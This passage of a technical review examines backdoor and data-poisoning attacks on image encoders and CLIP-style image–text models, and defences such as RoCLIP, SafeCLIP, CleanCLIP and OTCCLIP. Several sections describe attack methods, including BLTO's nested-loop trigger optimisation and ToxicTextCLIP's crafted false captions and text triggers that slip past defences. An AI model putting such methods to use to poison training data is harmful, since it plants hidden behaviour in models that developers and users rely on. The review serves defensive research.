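A uniformity loss also pushes apart images in harmless clusters, such as images of the same class. In a dataset with 100 equal classes, each class makes up 1% of the images, the same share as the poison in the first row of the table. If any two images of the same class have a similarity of 0.5, the other members of the class supply about 7% of an image's own average, compared with 27% for poisoned images. The loss pushes harder on the poisoned images because their cluster is tighter, but a weight large enough to break up that cluster may also start to scatter a harmless class such as Rottweilers.

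The gap between 27% and 7% depends entirely on how tightly the triggered images cluster. Li and colleagues found tight clusters in the attacks they studied, but an attack can work without them. Triggered images spread as widely across the target class's region as its real members would still get the wrong label, and a uniformity loss would affect them in the same way as the real members.

### When SIGReg overlooks missing dimensions

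In November 2026, Das and Chaudhari showed that SIGReg can be low even when the embeddings are far from an isotropic Gaussian. They took batches of 256 embeddings in a 64-dimensional space, restricted each batch to 48 of the dimensions, and used gradient descent to make SIGReg as small as possible. They treated SIGReg as a statistical test at the 5% level, comparing these batches with 1,000 batches from a true isotropic Gaussian. Every 48-dimensional batch passed, with a lower value than any of the Gaussian batches, and 90% of the batches restricted to 32 dimensions also passed. In a 256-dimensional space, a batch could pass with three-quarters of its dimensions missing.

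Checking more directions did not help, but a larger batch did. If the embeddings fill only *r* of *d* dimensions, the variance of their projections differs from one random direction to the next, and the size of that variation is:

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

The variance measured from *n* embeddings also fluctuates by chance, by about 2/*n* on the same scale. When the embeddings use 48 of 64 dimensions, the missing dimensions contribute 0.010. Chance contributes 0.008 in a batch of 256, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. In a batch of 1,024, chance contributes only 0.002, and SIGReg did reject the 48-dimensional batches at that size.

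Das and Chaudhari optimised their batches specifically to get past SIGReg, which ordinary training might not do. Yet they found a similar weakness in an encoder trained with SIGReg on a set of small photographs from 200 classes. After 200 epochs its embeddings effectively used about 40 of their 64 dimensions. (The two researchers argue that embeddings should not be isotropic in any case, because ambiguous pictures are better off with shorter vectors.)

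A backdoor should be harder to catch than these collapsed batches because it compresses only the embeddings of triggered images, and the rest of the batch can still fill all the dimensions. In another experiment, closer to that situation, they replaced some embeddings in a batch with copies of others, which produces very small, tight clusters. One copied pair in a batch of 256 raises the expected value of SIGReg by 0.8%, far less than it varies by chance. Using more directions or larger batches doesn't change that percentage if the share of copies stays the same. SIGReg detected the copies in every trial only when there were 32 pairs, a quarter of the batch.

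Das and Chaudhari propose a different penalty, which compares the cosine similarities of all pairs in a batch with those expected from random directions. A single copied pair made the penalty 6.2 times as large as normal, so penalising individual pairs looks more promising against small clusters than penalising the overall shape. But exact copies are easy to detect. When the researchers instead used a second augmented view of the same picture, and an encoder trained with the new penalty, they had to average over seven batches to detect 5% duplication clearly. Poisoned images are probably less alike than two views of one picture, since each usually shows a different picture.

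Web data also contain far more harmless duplicates than poisoned examples. Das and Chaudhari mention that the developers of DINOv2, a large image encoder, removed about 200 million near-duplicates from 1.3 billion crawled images. Unless developers remove such duplicates, a penalty sensitive to near-identical embeddings will mostly react to repeated product photographs and stock images.

### An attack designed to survive spreading

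In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take the closest look at spreading during an actual attack. They argue that alignment and uniformity have opposite effects on a backdoor. Alignment ties the trigger to the target class, but uniformity may loosen that tie because it pushes different poisoned images away from one another, even though they share a trigger and a class. On this view, earlier attacks did poorly because their designers chose a fixed trigger without considering how training would affect it.

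Their own attack, BLTO, learns its trigger with two nested loops:

1. The inner loop trains a stand-in encoder on poisoned data, to imitate what the victim will do.
2. The outer loop adjusts a small network that adds the trigger to images, so that the stand-in encoder places triggered images close to real images of the target class.
3. The loops alternate, and the attacker restarts the stand-in encoder from time to time so that the trigger does not depend on one particular encoder.

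The resulting trigger differs from image to image and changes each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. The attacker never touches the victim's training process. Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, using trucks as the target class, and compared BLTO with two earlier attacks on three pre-training methods. The third method, SimSiam, resembles BYOL in matching two views without negatives. The attack success rates were:

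| Attack | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 20.8% | 17.0% | 12.9% |
| CTRL | 32.2% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| BLTO | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |

The stand-in encoder always used SimSiam, which means the trigger transferred to victim models trained with different objectives. Clean accuracy stayed at about 90% or above in every case.

Sun and colleagues also recorded the alignment and uniformity losses of the backdoored images during training. BLTO had a lower alignment loss than the other attacks and a clearly higher uniformity loss, meaning that its backdoored images stayed closer together. They saw the same pattern with all three methods and concluded that BLTO resists the spreading force better than the other attacks.

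This correlation would probably appear whatever the cause. A backdoor works by gathering triggered images in one region of the embedding space, so a strong backdoor will tend to have a high uniformity loss on those images. The loss may therefore only be another measure of the backdoor's success.

The attacks also differ in how well their triggers survive the random alterations that create the views. On ImageNet-100 with SimSiam, adding blur to the victim's alterations cut CTRL's success from 36% to 1% but left BLTO's at 99%. A trigger that disappears from half the views will do badly with or without a spreading force. Removing BLTO's inner loop is a somewhat better test of spreading, since the attack then no longer adapts to the victim's training. Without the loop, BLTO's success fell from 91% to 72% on SimCLR and from 85% to 17% on SimSiam. However, the inner loop imitates all of training,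 so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop is due to spreading.

Chen and colleagues raise a more serious doubt. In their tests, BLTO's triggers made images look so much like the target class that 80% to 90% of them fooled classifiers built on encoders trained without poisoned data. After they corrected for this, BLTO's success rate was only 9% to 18% on CIFAR-10, though it was 23% to 47% on ImageNet-100. If they are right, most of BLTO's success on CIFAR-10 comes from altering the test image, not from corrupting the embedding space, so that success is weak evidence about whether spreading embeddings apart weakens a backdoor.

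Sun and colleagues, however, list a success rate of about 10%, which is chance, for encoders trained without poison. The two groups' encoders were quite different, with clean accuracy for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 at around 90% for Sun and colleagues and 71% for Chen and colleagues. The older attack of Saha and colleagues also did much better in the second group's tests, reaching 69% with half as much poison as was used for the 21% in the table above. Given such differences between laboratories, comparing attacks is a poor way to estimate the effect of one term in the loss.

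### Changing the temperature

In one experiment, Sun and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by keeping BLTO fixed and changing the victim's temperature τ in SimCLR. A negative with similarity *s* pushes on the anchor in proportion to *e*<sup>s/τ</sup>, so the temperature determines how much of the push comes from close neighbours. A negative at similarity 0.9 has about three times the weight of one at similarity 0 when τ is 0.8, and about 8,000 times the weight when τ is 0.1. A low temperature therefore drives apart embeddings that are already close, as those of poisoned images tend to be.

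The results need some interpretation, because the paper appears to have exchanged the numbers in two small tables. The one labelled as a comparison of attacks gives a success rate of 91% for an encoder with no backdoor, and its next column repeats the paper's default SimCLR result to the decimal. If those numbers in fact belong to the temperature experiment, they are:

| Temperature | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
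|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 85.4% |
| 0.2 (default) | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| 0.5 | 95.5% | 90.0% |
| 0.8 | 96.8% | 89.4% |

Attack success falls as lower temperatures make close neighbours repel each other more strongly, but only by six percentage points over the whole range, and the lowest temperature reduces clean accuracy by almost five points. The fall cannot be attributed to spreading alone, because the temperature also rescales the alignment term. Chen and colleagues found that BLTO's triggers can fool a clean encoder. If so, no change to the victim's training is likely to make much difference. The same experiment with an ordinary fixed trigger would have been more informative.

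### Backdoors that fade during training

Chen and colleagues observed another possible effect of spreading. They tracked the success rate of CorruptEncoder, an attack that builds images with the target object and the trigger side by side, so that random crops often pair one with the other. On ImageNet-100, with both MoCo v2 and BYOL, the success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined. In their main comparison, measured at the end of training, it was 55% for MoCo v2 and 20% for BYOL. The CTRL attack showed a similar trend on CIFAR-10.

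They conjecture that uniformity dominates in the later epochs and weakens the connection between the trigger and the target class, but they did not test this. The result for BYOL does not fit the idea very well, because BYOL ended with the lower success rate even though it has no negatives to push embeddings apart. Its embeddings must still spread to some extent to avoid collapse, but its loss has no uniformity term that could grow more influential late in training. A simpler explanation is that the encoder keeps getting better at recognising objects, so the picture behind the trigger gradually has more influence. The falling learning rate could also play a part.

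Whatever the reason, a defender could not rely on the decline, since Noisy Alignment was still effective at the end of training.

### What a controlled test would involve

None of these papers varies the weight of a spreading penalty on poisoned data while keeping everything else the same. The researchers who introduced the penalties were studying collapse and embedding quality, and backdoor researchers have mostly taken the training objective as given.

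The experiment would not be difficult. Wang and Isola showed that an encoder trained only on an alignment loss and a uniformity loss can match or outperform one trained with contrastive learning. The two losses are separate, so a researcher could double or halve the weight on uniformity without touching alignment, whereas changing the temperature affects both. The researcher would keep the poison, the random alterations and the length of training fixed. The test would need several target classes, because success varies so widely between them, and a clean encoder trained at each weight to measure how often the trigger works without any poison.

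A fall in attack success at equal clean accuracy would be the first direct evidence that spreading embeddings apart weakens a backdoor. The next step would be to test an adaptive attack, which BLTO's existing method allows. The attacker would only have to add the same uniformity loss to the stand-in encoder's training and use the outer loop to search for a trigger that survives it.

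## Can image–text pre-training avoid learning poisoned pairs?

On small datasets, it largely can. Since 2023, researchers have built several defences for CLIP-style pre-training and tested them on deliberately poisoned data, so the evidence is much more direct than for spreading penalties. In their designers' tests, the defences often cut attack success rates from over 90% to zero or close to it. But most of the protection seems to come from controlling which images and captions the model aligns, and less from terms that shape the embedding space. A newer attack has defeated some of these defences, and the designers tested them on at most three million pairs, under 1% of the data used to train OpenAI's CLIP.

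### CLIP's loss

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which map into the same embedding space. For a batch of *N* pairs, let *u*<sub>j</sub> be the embedding of image *j* and *v*<sub>j</sub> the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The loss is:

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_j\cdot v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_j\cdot v_k/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_j\cdot v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_k\cdot v_j/\tau}}\right]$$

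This is InfoNCE applied in both directions, from image to caption in the first logarithm and from caption to image in the second. The model learns the temperature τ along with its other parameters.

In a batch of 512 pairs, training increases the similarity between image and caption in the 512 matching combinations and reduces it in the 261,632 mismatched ones. If an attacker pairs a photograph of a cat with the caption "a plane on the runway", the loss treats this pair as one of the 512 matches.

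The loss never compares two images or two captions with each other. A defender can therefore either change which images and captions count as matches or add loss terms that act on images alone or text alone. The first approach is closer to data selection, and the second is embedding regularisation in the usual sense.

### RoCLIP replaces the captions

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, introduced RoCLIP, which changes which captions the images are matched with during training. They had noticed that clean pairs become similar faster than poisoned ones early in training. Thousands of cat photographs with captions about cats teach the model the same association, but they don't reinforce the link between a cat photograph and a caption about a plane. For a while, that photograph is closer to other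 captions about cats than to its own false caption.

RoCLIP makes use of this delay as follows:

1. It keeps a pool of recent caption embeddings, equal in number to 2% of the dataset, and replaces the oldest as training proceeds.
2. In every third epoch, it ignores each image's own caption and pairs the image with the nearest caption in the pool.
3. In the other epochs, it uses the original pairs and the ordinary CLIP loss.
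4. Throughout, it randomly alters both halves of each pair, with crops, colour changes and blur for images, and synonyms and deleted words for captions.

RoCLIP keeps the form of the loss and adds no penalty term, but it replaces *v*<sub>j</sub> with the nearest caption in the pool. It doesn't discard any images, so it constrains alignment rather than filtering the data.

The main test used one million pairs drawn at random from Conceptual Captions (CC3M), which has about three million captioned web images. The team chose 16 target images and gave each 50 false captions. After ordinary CLIP training, 15 of the 16 images were classified in the attacker's class (93.75%), compared with two after RoCLIP training (12.5%). In a backdoor attack with 150 poisoned images, RoCLIP reduced the success rate from 78% to zero.

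Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, while linear-probe accuracy rose on nine of ten datasets, by as much as 12 points. It would be odd for a defence to improve a model that much, and an experiment with 100,000 pairs shows where the improvement came from:

| Training | Targeted attack success | Backdoor success | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
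| CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% | 37.4% |
| CLIP with random alterations | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% | 48.4% |
| CLIP with caption pool | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% | 36.5% |
| RoCLIP (both) | 0% | 0% | 67.1% | 39.6% |

The random alterations alone improved accuracy and stopped most of the attacks. Adding the pool stopped the rest but lowered accuracy by about six points on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100. These drops are a fairer measure of the pool's effect on accuracy than a comparison with plain CLIP.

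Defending against stronger attacks reduced accuracy more. When Yang and colleagues swapped captions every second epoch instead of every third, RoCLIP blocked all the targeted attacks at poison rates up to 0.5%, and 87.5% of them at 1%. But zero-shot accuracy fell from 35% to 21% on CIFAR-10, and from 35% to 17% on Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects.

### SafeCLIP delays suspicious pairs

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) followed their earlier RoCLIP with SafeCLIP, which combines data selection with a loss on the embeddings. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, they argue that a defence has to keep poisoned pairs out of the CLIP loss from the start. In their experiments, a single epoch of ordinary training at a poison rate of 0.01% made poisoned pairs indistinguishable from clean ones.

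SafeCLIP works in four stages:

1. For five epochs, it trains the encoders separately, using contrastive learning on images alone and on captions alone. The cat photograph moves towards other cats and its false caption towards other captions about planes.
2. It makes one pass over all the pairs with the CLIP loss, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This loosely connects the big clusters, cats with captions about cats, without giving individual false pairs time to take hold.
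3. It measures the cosine similarity of every pair and fits a Gaussian mixture, which models the scores as two overlapping bell curves. Pairs with more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher curve form the safe set. All the others are risky.
4. It applies the CLIP loss only to safe pairs, and the within-modality loss to the images and captions of risky ones. After each epoch it ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by one percentage point of the data.

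The loss in the final stage is:

$$L_{\text{SafeCLIP}} = L_{\text{unimodal}}(D_{\text{risky}}) + L_{\text{CLIP}}(D_{\text{safe}})$$

The first term constrains the embeddings, and the division into *D*<sub>risky</sub> and *D*<sub>safe</sub> selects the data. A risky image is still used to train the image encoder, but its caption does not affect the image's embedding.

SafeCLIP's within-modality loss differs from SimCLR's only by replacing one of the two views of an image with that view's nearest neighbour from a pool of other images. Matching two views of the same triggered image encourages the clustering seen in the attack of Saha and colleagues. With the replacement, the encoder has to match a triggered image of a cat with a different image, usually one without the trigger.

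#### Attack success and accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP on CC3M, on a million-pair sample of it (CC1M), and on two smaller collections of described photographs, MSCOCO and Visual Genome. They used targeted poisoning and four backdoors:

- BadNet adds a visible patch.
- Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole image.
- WaNet warps the image slightly.
- The label-consistent attack adds a trigger only to images that really show the target class, and leaves their captions alone.

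Poison made up 0.05% of the data for targeted attacks and BadNet, and 0.15% for the other backdoors.

SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning to zero on all four datasets, from 94% on the two larger ones and 62.5% on the other two. It also reduced three of the backdoors to zero on every dataset, but the Blended backdoor still succeeded 0.3% of the time on CC3M, 2% on MSCOCO and 5% on Visual Genome. The targeted poisoning result is based on 16 target images, so it shows that the attack rarely works but can't establish that it never does. A defence with a true failure rate of 17% would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 16 independent trials.

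SafeCLIP preserved accuracy much better than RoCLIP. Averaged over ten datasets after training on CC3M, SafeCLIP was 0.9 points above plain CLIP in zero-shot accuracy and 0.5 points above it with a linear probe, while RoCLIP was 9.7 and 8.3 points below. On ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy was 19.4% for CLIP, 18.2% for SafeCLIP and 5.8% for RoCLIP. RoCLIP trained for only 24 epochs, against 48 for the others, because longer training makes it easier to attack. The shorter training explains part of its deficit, but a developer using RoCLIP would face the same limit. SafeCLIP also applies random alterations to the safe pairs. If the CLIP baseline had none, as in the RoCLIP experiments, the comparison favours SafeCLIP.

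The five warm-up epochs and the other steps increased training time by about 30%.

#### Which parts matter

The warm-up needs both kinds of training, in the right amounts. This table gives the share of poisoned pairs that ended up in the safe set when Yang and colleagues varied the two:

| Within-modality epochs | Slow CLIP passes | Poisoned pairs that reached the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
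| 5 | 1 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0 | 12.28% |
| 5 | 2 | 6.8% |

Without a CLIP pass, images and captions are not yet usefully related, so their similarity gives little information about which pairs are false. After two passes, the model has begun to learn the false pairs too.

The within-modality loss also matters after the warm-up. When the team stopped applying it to risky pairs, targeted poisoning succeeded on two of the 16 images in each of the three datasets. Without the nearest-neighbour pool, it succeeded on two to four. Both results are far below the 10 to 15 successes against plain CLIP, which suggests that keeping pairs out of the CLIP loss provides most of the protection and that the within-modality loss helps keep the selection accurate.

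At the 90% threshold, the first safe set held only 11% of CC1M, 10% of MSCOCO and 7% of Visual Genome. Lowering the threshold to 50% raised those shares to between 45% and 66%, but on CC1M it also admitted about 17 times as much poison. The safe set grows during training, and on CC1M it contained 80% of the data after 64 epochs, with attack success still at zero. It can't grow to include all the data without including all the poison. Some clean pairs therefore never contribute to alignment, and these are likely to be unusual ones, such as a photograph with an ironic caption or a rare species under its Latin name.

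SafeCLIP also becomes less effective as the poison rate rises. On CC1M, one targeted attack in 16 succeeded when the rate doubled to 0.1%. At 0.5%, the warm-up could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones, although SafeCLIP's developers suggest that a small trusted dataset would help.

#### An attack on the images alone

SafeCLIP trains on images without their captions, so it might be vulnerable to attacks designed for image-only encoders. Yang and colleagues tested one such attack on CC1M, adding triggers to images of the target class and keeping their captions correct. SafeCLIP put about 95% of these images in the risky set, and the backdoor never worked through a linear probe at poison rates of up to 0.15%. The team credits the nearest-neighbour pool and the random alterations, but doesn't report the attack's success rate on an undefended encoder. A trigger that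 survives blur, like BLTO's, would be a harder test.

### When a within-modality loss fails to help

SafeCLIP's success might suggest that a within-modality loss is a good defence in itself. CleanCLIP shows otherwise. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, designed it to repair a poisoned model by training it further on clean pairs, with this objective:

$$L_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SS}}$$

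*L*<sub>SS</sub> applies a SimCLR-style loss to images and captions separately. Bansal and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight. They also tried the same objective during pre-training on the poisoned data, which makes it an embedding regulariser in the sense used here. They poisoned 1,500 of the three million pairs in CC3M, with "banana" as the target class, and measured these attack success rates:

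| Backdoor | Poisoned pre-training, CLIP loss | Poisoned pre-training, both losses | Repair on clean data, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9% | 90.7% | 10.5% |
| Blended | 99.5% | 99.2% | 9.8% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Label-consistent | 83.6% | 0.01% | 11.1% |

During a repair, no pair in the data connects the trigger with bananas, so the within-modality loss can rearrange the triggered images by their content. In the poisoned model, an image and its copy with a Blended trigger had an average cosine similarity of about 0.19. The repair raised this to 0.72, not far below the 0.80 of a model never trained on poisoned data.

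In poisoned pre-training, the CLIP loss keeps renewing the connection between triggered images and false captions, and the within-modality loss may even make this easier. Yang and colleagues explain in the SafeCLIP paper that the image loss could gather the triggered images into a cluster, and the text loss could do the same for the false captions. The CLIP loss would then have to connect only two compact clusters instead of hundreds of scattered pairs, which should strengthen the backdoor.

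They add that using CleanCLIP's objective on poisoned data increases attack success, and cite their own RoCLIP experiments to confirm this. But the published figures from those experiments show no increase. With 100,000 pairs, the added loss cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to 25% and left that of a backdoor attack at 49%. Bansal and colleagues also measured decreases, most of them small. The clustering argument is still plausible, and it fits the higher attack success measured when SafeCLIP was run without its nearest-neighbour pool. But none of these experiments shows that a within-modality loss makes an attack on CLIP more successful.

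The clearest harm from adding a within-modality loss appears when the model is later repaired. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) pre-trained models on poisoned sets of three and six million pairs, some with the CLIP loss alone and some with a within-modality loss added. The added loss improved clean accuracy. But CleanCLIP, the repair method they used, removed the backdoor from the models trained with the added loss only when it also significantly damaged their accuracy, whereas it could repair those trained with the CLIP loss alone without this damage. A developer who adds this regulariser as a precaution, without also controlling which pairs the model aligns, may therefore make a backdoor harder to remove.

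The label-consistent attack is an exception worth noticing, because the added loss nearly eliminated it. In that attack the picture really does show a banana, so an encoder that learns more about the content of images has less need of the trigger to match the caption. In the other three attacks, the trigger is the only thing in the image that predicts the caption, and better image features don't change that. (*L*<sub>SS</sub> also brings in altered copies of each image, which may account for some of the effect.)

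### OTCCLIP matches parts of images to words

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both judge a pair by a single similarity score between an embedding of the whole image and an embedding of the whole caption. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this score reflects the general subject and can miss a detail that shows the caption is false. Its method, OTCCLIP, compares patches of the image with individual tokens of the caption.

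It does so with optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest overall assignment between two sets. Let *C*<sub>uv</sub> be the cost of matching patch *u* with token *v*, defined as one minus their similarity, and let *T*<sub>uv</sub> be the amount of patch *u*'s weight that goes to token *v*. The distance between the image and the caption is:

$$M = \min_{T}\sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\,C_{uv}$$

The plan *T* must use all of each patch's weight and fill each token's quota. OTCCLIP adds an entropy term that makes the minimum quicker to compute.

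In an invented example, a photograph has two patches, a dog and some grass, each with half the weight. For a caption with the tokens "dog" and "grass", the correct matches have transport costs of 0.2 and 0.3, and the crossed matches have costs of at least 0.8. The lowest-cost plan uses the correct matches, for a total of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. For a false caption with "plane" and "grass", the grass still has a cost of 0.3, but the dog has to be matched to "plane" at a cost of 0.9, so the total rises to 0.60. A single similarity score for the whole caption might have been fairly high because the grass matches.

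OTCCLIP uses this distance in the same way that RoCLIP uses similarity, to give each image the best caption from a pool, here of 10,000. It then trains on the new pairs with three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + 2\,L_{\text{across}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{within}}$$

*L*<sub>across</sub> is the transport distance between an image and its new caption, so lowering it pulls matching patches and tokens together. *L*<sub>within</sub>, which applies every second epoch, is the transport distance from an image's patches to themselves, plus the same for the caption's tokens. Zhang and colleagues intend this term to preserve the relationships inside each modality. As they write it, however, the transport plan with the smallest distance sends every patch to itself, and that distance is zero if the features have length 1. The term can then influence training only through the entropy adjustment.

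#### Results at higher poison rates

Zhang and colleagues used far more poison than the earlier tests. It made up 0.5% of the data for every attack on CC1M and for targeted attacks on the other two datasets, where the backdoors used 5%. The attack success rates were:

| Dataset | Attack | CLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1M | Targeted | 93.8% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
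| CC1M | BadNet | 93.3% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |
| CC1M | Label-consistent | 71.0% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CC1M | Blended | 99.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| CC1M | WaNet | 97.4% | 26.3% | 3.4% | 0% |
| MSCOCO | Targeted | 68.8% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| MSCOCO | BadNet | 31.0% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| MSCOCO | Label-consistent | 68.0% | 11.5% | 0% | 0% |
| MSCOCO | Blended | 92.5% | 43.6% | 36.7% | 0% |
| MSCOCO | WaNet | 11.7% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
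| Visual Genome | Targeted | 75.0% | 37.5% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Visual Genome | BadNet | 6.9% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Visual Genome | Label-consistent | 32.8% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Visual Genome | Blended | 87.0% | 19.6% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Visual Genome | WaNet | 20.0% | 9.7% | 0% | 0% |

OTCCLIP did at least as well as the defences it was compared with against every attack. The comparison with RoCLIP needs some caution, because the original RoCLIP experiments reported no successful targeted attacks at a 0.5% poison rate on a million pairs from the same source, whereas more than half succeeded in this comparison. SafeCLIP did better than its designers' warning about a 0.5% poison rate would suggest.

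OTCCLIP averaged 13.1% zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets, against 11.7% for SafeCLIP, 10.4% for CLIP and 9.3% for RoCLIP. But the figures for the other three methods are not the accuracies of the models in the table above. They match figures in the RoCLIP and SafeCLIP papers, which come from runs with less poison and, in RoCLIP's case, from its gentler setting.

Zhang and colleagues also criticise SafeCLIP for wasting data. They write that at a poison rate of 0.5%, it puts more than 70% of the clean pairs in the risky set, where the model never learns to connect image and caption. But SafeCLIP deliberately starts with about 90% of the data in that set, even at a poison rate of 0.05%, so the criticism holds only if many clean pairs are still there at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues don't distinguish this final share from the initial one.

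#### Matching does the defending

OTCCLIP's ablation, on CC1M, is the best evidence on whether embedding losses or the choice of pairs provides the protection:

| Version | Targeted attack success | Zero-shot, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full OTCCLIP | 0% | 41.9% | 79.2% |
| Ordinary similarity instead of transport matching | 12.5% | 36.5% | 75.0% |
| No loss across modalities | 0% | 39.6% | 76.5% |
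| No loss within modalities | 0% | 40.2% | 78.1% |

Removing either alignment loss lowered accuracy by one to three points but left the attack's success rate at zero. Attacks succeeded only when the way OTCCLIP chose captions was changed. On this evidence, the alignment losses improve the model's accuracy but do little to defend it. A stronger attack might have revealed a defensive benefit that this test couldn't detect, since the success rate was already zero without either loss.

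The better matching takes a lot of computation because each image needs a separate transport calculation for every caption in the pool, and each calculation takes several rounds of approximation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit the method on large datasets.

### Better-written poison

All these defences rely on poisoned pairs looking mismatched early in training. The attackers in the tests made the mismatches easy to detect, because they mostly took false captions from existing data, regardless of what else those captions mentioned.

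Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, put more effort into the text. They selected and generated captions that fit the target class closely, including in the background details. They trained on a million pairs from CC3M, with 24 target images and 35 false captions for each. Their comparison with an older method of choosing captions gave these success rates for targeted poisoning:

| Defence | Older method | ToxicTextCLIP |
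|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 95.8% |
| RoCLIP | 33.3% | 70.8% |
| CleanCLIP, as a repair | 45.8% | 75.0% |
| SafeCLIP | 25.0% | 64.2% |

SafeCLIP was again the strongest of the three, but the attack still succeeded almost two-thirds of the time. Yao and colleagues did not test OTCCLIP. Its finer matching might detect more mismatches, since the image still doesn't show what the caption describes, but captions written to be typical of their class would also be good candidates in its pool.

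The better captions explain only part of the difference from earlier results. Even the older method succeeded 25% of the time against SafeCLIP, whereas the SafeCLIP paper reported zero for similar attacks. Yao and colleagues trained for ten epochs rather than the original 48, so the defence may have been working under conditions it wasn't tuned for. It may instead be more fragile than the original tests implied. An independent replication with the original settings would help to settle which.

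The same study put backdoor triggers in the text, whereas the original tests of RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP used triggers only in images. When a trigger sentence was added to a search query, the attacker's chosen class came first 99% of the time without a defence, 91% with RoCLIP and 61% with SafeCLIP. A defence can therefore protect the image encoder fairly well but leave the text encoder exposed.

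### From three million pairs to hundreds of millions

The largest pre-training run for any of these three defences used CC3M, whereas OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs and Google trained a similar model, ALIGN, on about a billion. Bansal and colleagues got about 19% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after training on CC3M, while OpenAI's model with the same type of image encoder reaches about 60%. A defence that doesn't reduce a weak model's accuracy might still reduce a stronger model's, because the stronger model makes more fine distinctions that could be lost.

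Some of the evidence on scale is encouraging. SafeCLIP's first safe set grew from 6% of the data with 100,000 pairs to 11% with a million and 18% with three million, so SafeCLIP initially excluded a smaller share of the larger datasets. The safe set's poison rate was lower at a million pairs than at 100,000, though it rose somewhat at three million. A real attacker would also probably control a much smaller share of the data. The 300 pairs that Carlini and Terzis needed for a backdoor would be 0.000075% of CLIP's training set, hundreds of times below the rates in these tests.

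It is less clear that SafeCLIP's settings would carry over to larger datasets. The method depends on a single slow pass over the data, and a second pass let in about 75 times as many poisoned pairs. At the same batch size, one pass over 400 million pairs involves as many updates as 133 passes over CC3M. Each poisoned pair would still appear only once, and the same settings worked from MSCOCO's 80,000 pairs up to three million, so the method might still work. But a developer who had to adjust the learning rate for a larger run would have no labelled poisoned pairs to check the result against. The safe set also grows by only one percentage point per epoch, so a run of only a few epochs would leave most of its data out of the CLIP loss.

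Much of the newer work takes other approaches. *TraceGuard* (2026) and *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) try to identify the poisoned pairs. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2026) repair models after training because training CLIP from scratch is so expensive. This expense also makes it hard to test a pre-training defence at full size, since a fair comparison needs at least one defended and one undefended model trained on the same poisoned data.

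## Does regularisation help with noisy data when there is no attacker?

Regularisation sometimes helps with noisy data, but rarely in a way that would count as a defence. One method adds small random perturbations to embeddings during pre-training and noticeably improves image generators, but it does so even when the training data are clean. Other successful methods repair the features after pre-training or keep wrong labels out of pre-training. Resistance to random errors is also poor evidence of resistance to poisoning.

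### How random errors differ from poison

ImageNet has about 1,300 photographs of each class. If 10% of the Rottweilers get a random wrong label, about 130 photographs are spread among the other 999 classes. Most of those classes receive none, and hardly any receive more than one. An attacker who controlled the same 130 labels would assign them all to one class.

As a rough model, suppose each error moves a cluster of embeddings by one unit. A hundred errors in the same direction move it 100 units, but a hundred in random directions move it only about 10, because the total then grows with the square root of the number of errors.

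### Controlled noise in pre-training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind Noisy Alignment, ran the main experiments on noisy pre-training in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*. They pre-trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, both as a classifier on ImageNet and as the image encoder of a CLIP model on 15 million captioned photographs. They corrupted up to 30% of the data by switching class labels at random or swapping captions between images. *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, and to 27 million captioned images.

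Accuracy on ImageNet itself fell steadily. The CLIP figures are zero-shot:

| Wrong labels or captions | ResNet-50, labels | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B-16, labels | ViT-B-16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 32.6% | 78.7% | 45.4% |
| 5% | 79.2% | 30.9% | 78.1% | 44.1% |
| 10% | 78.6% | 29.5% | 77.2% | 43.2% |
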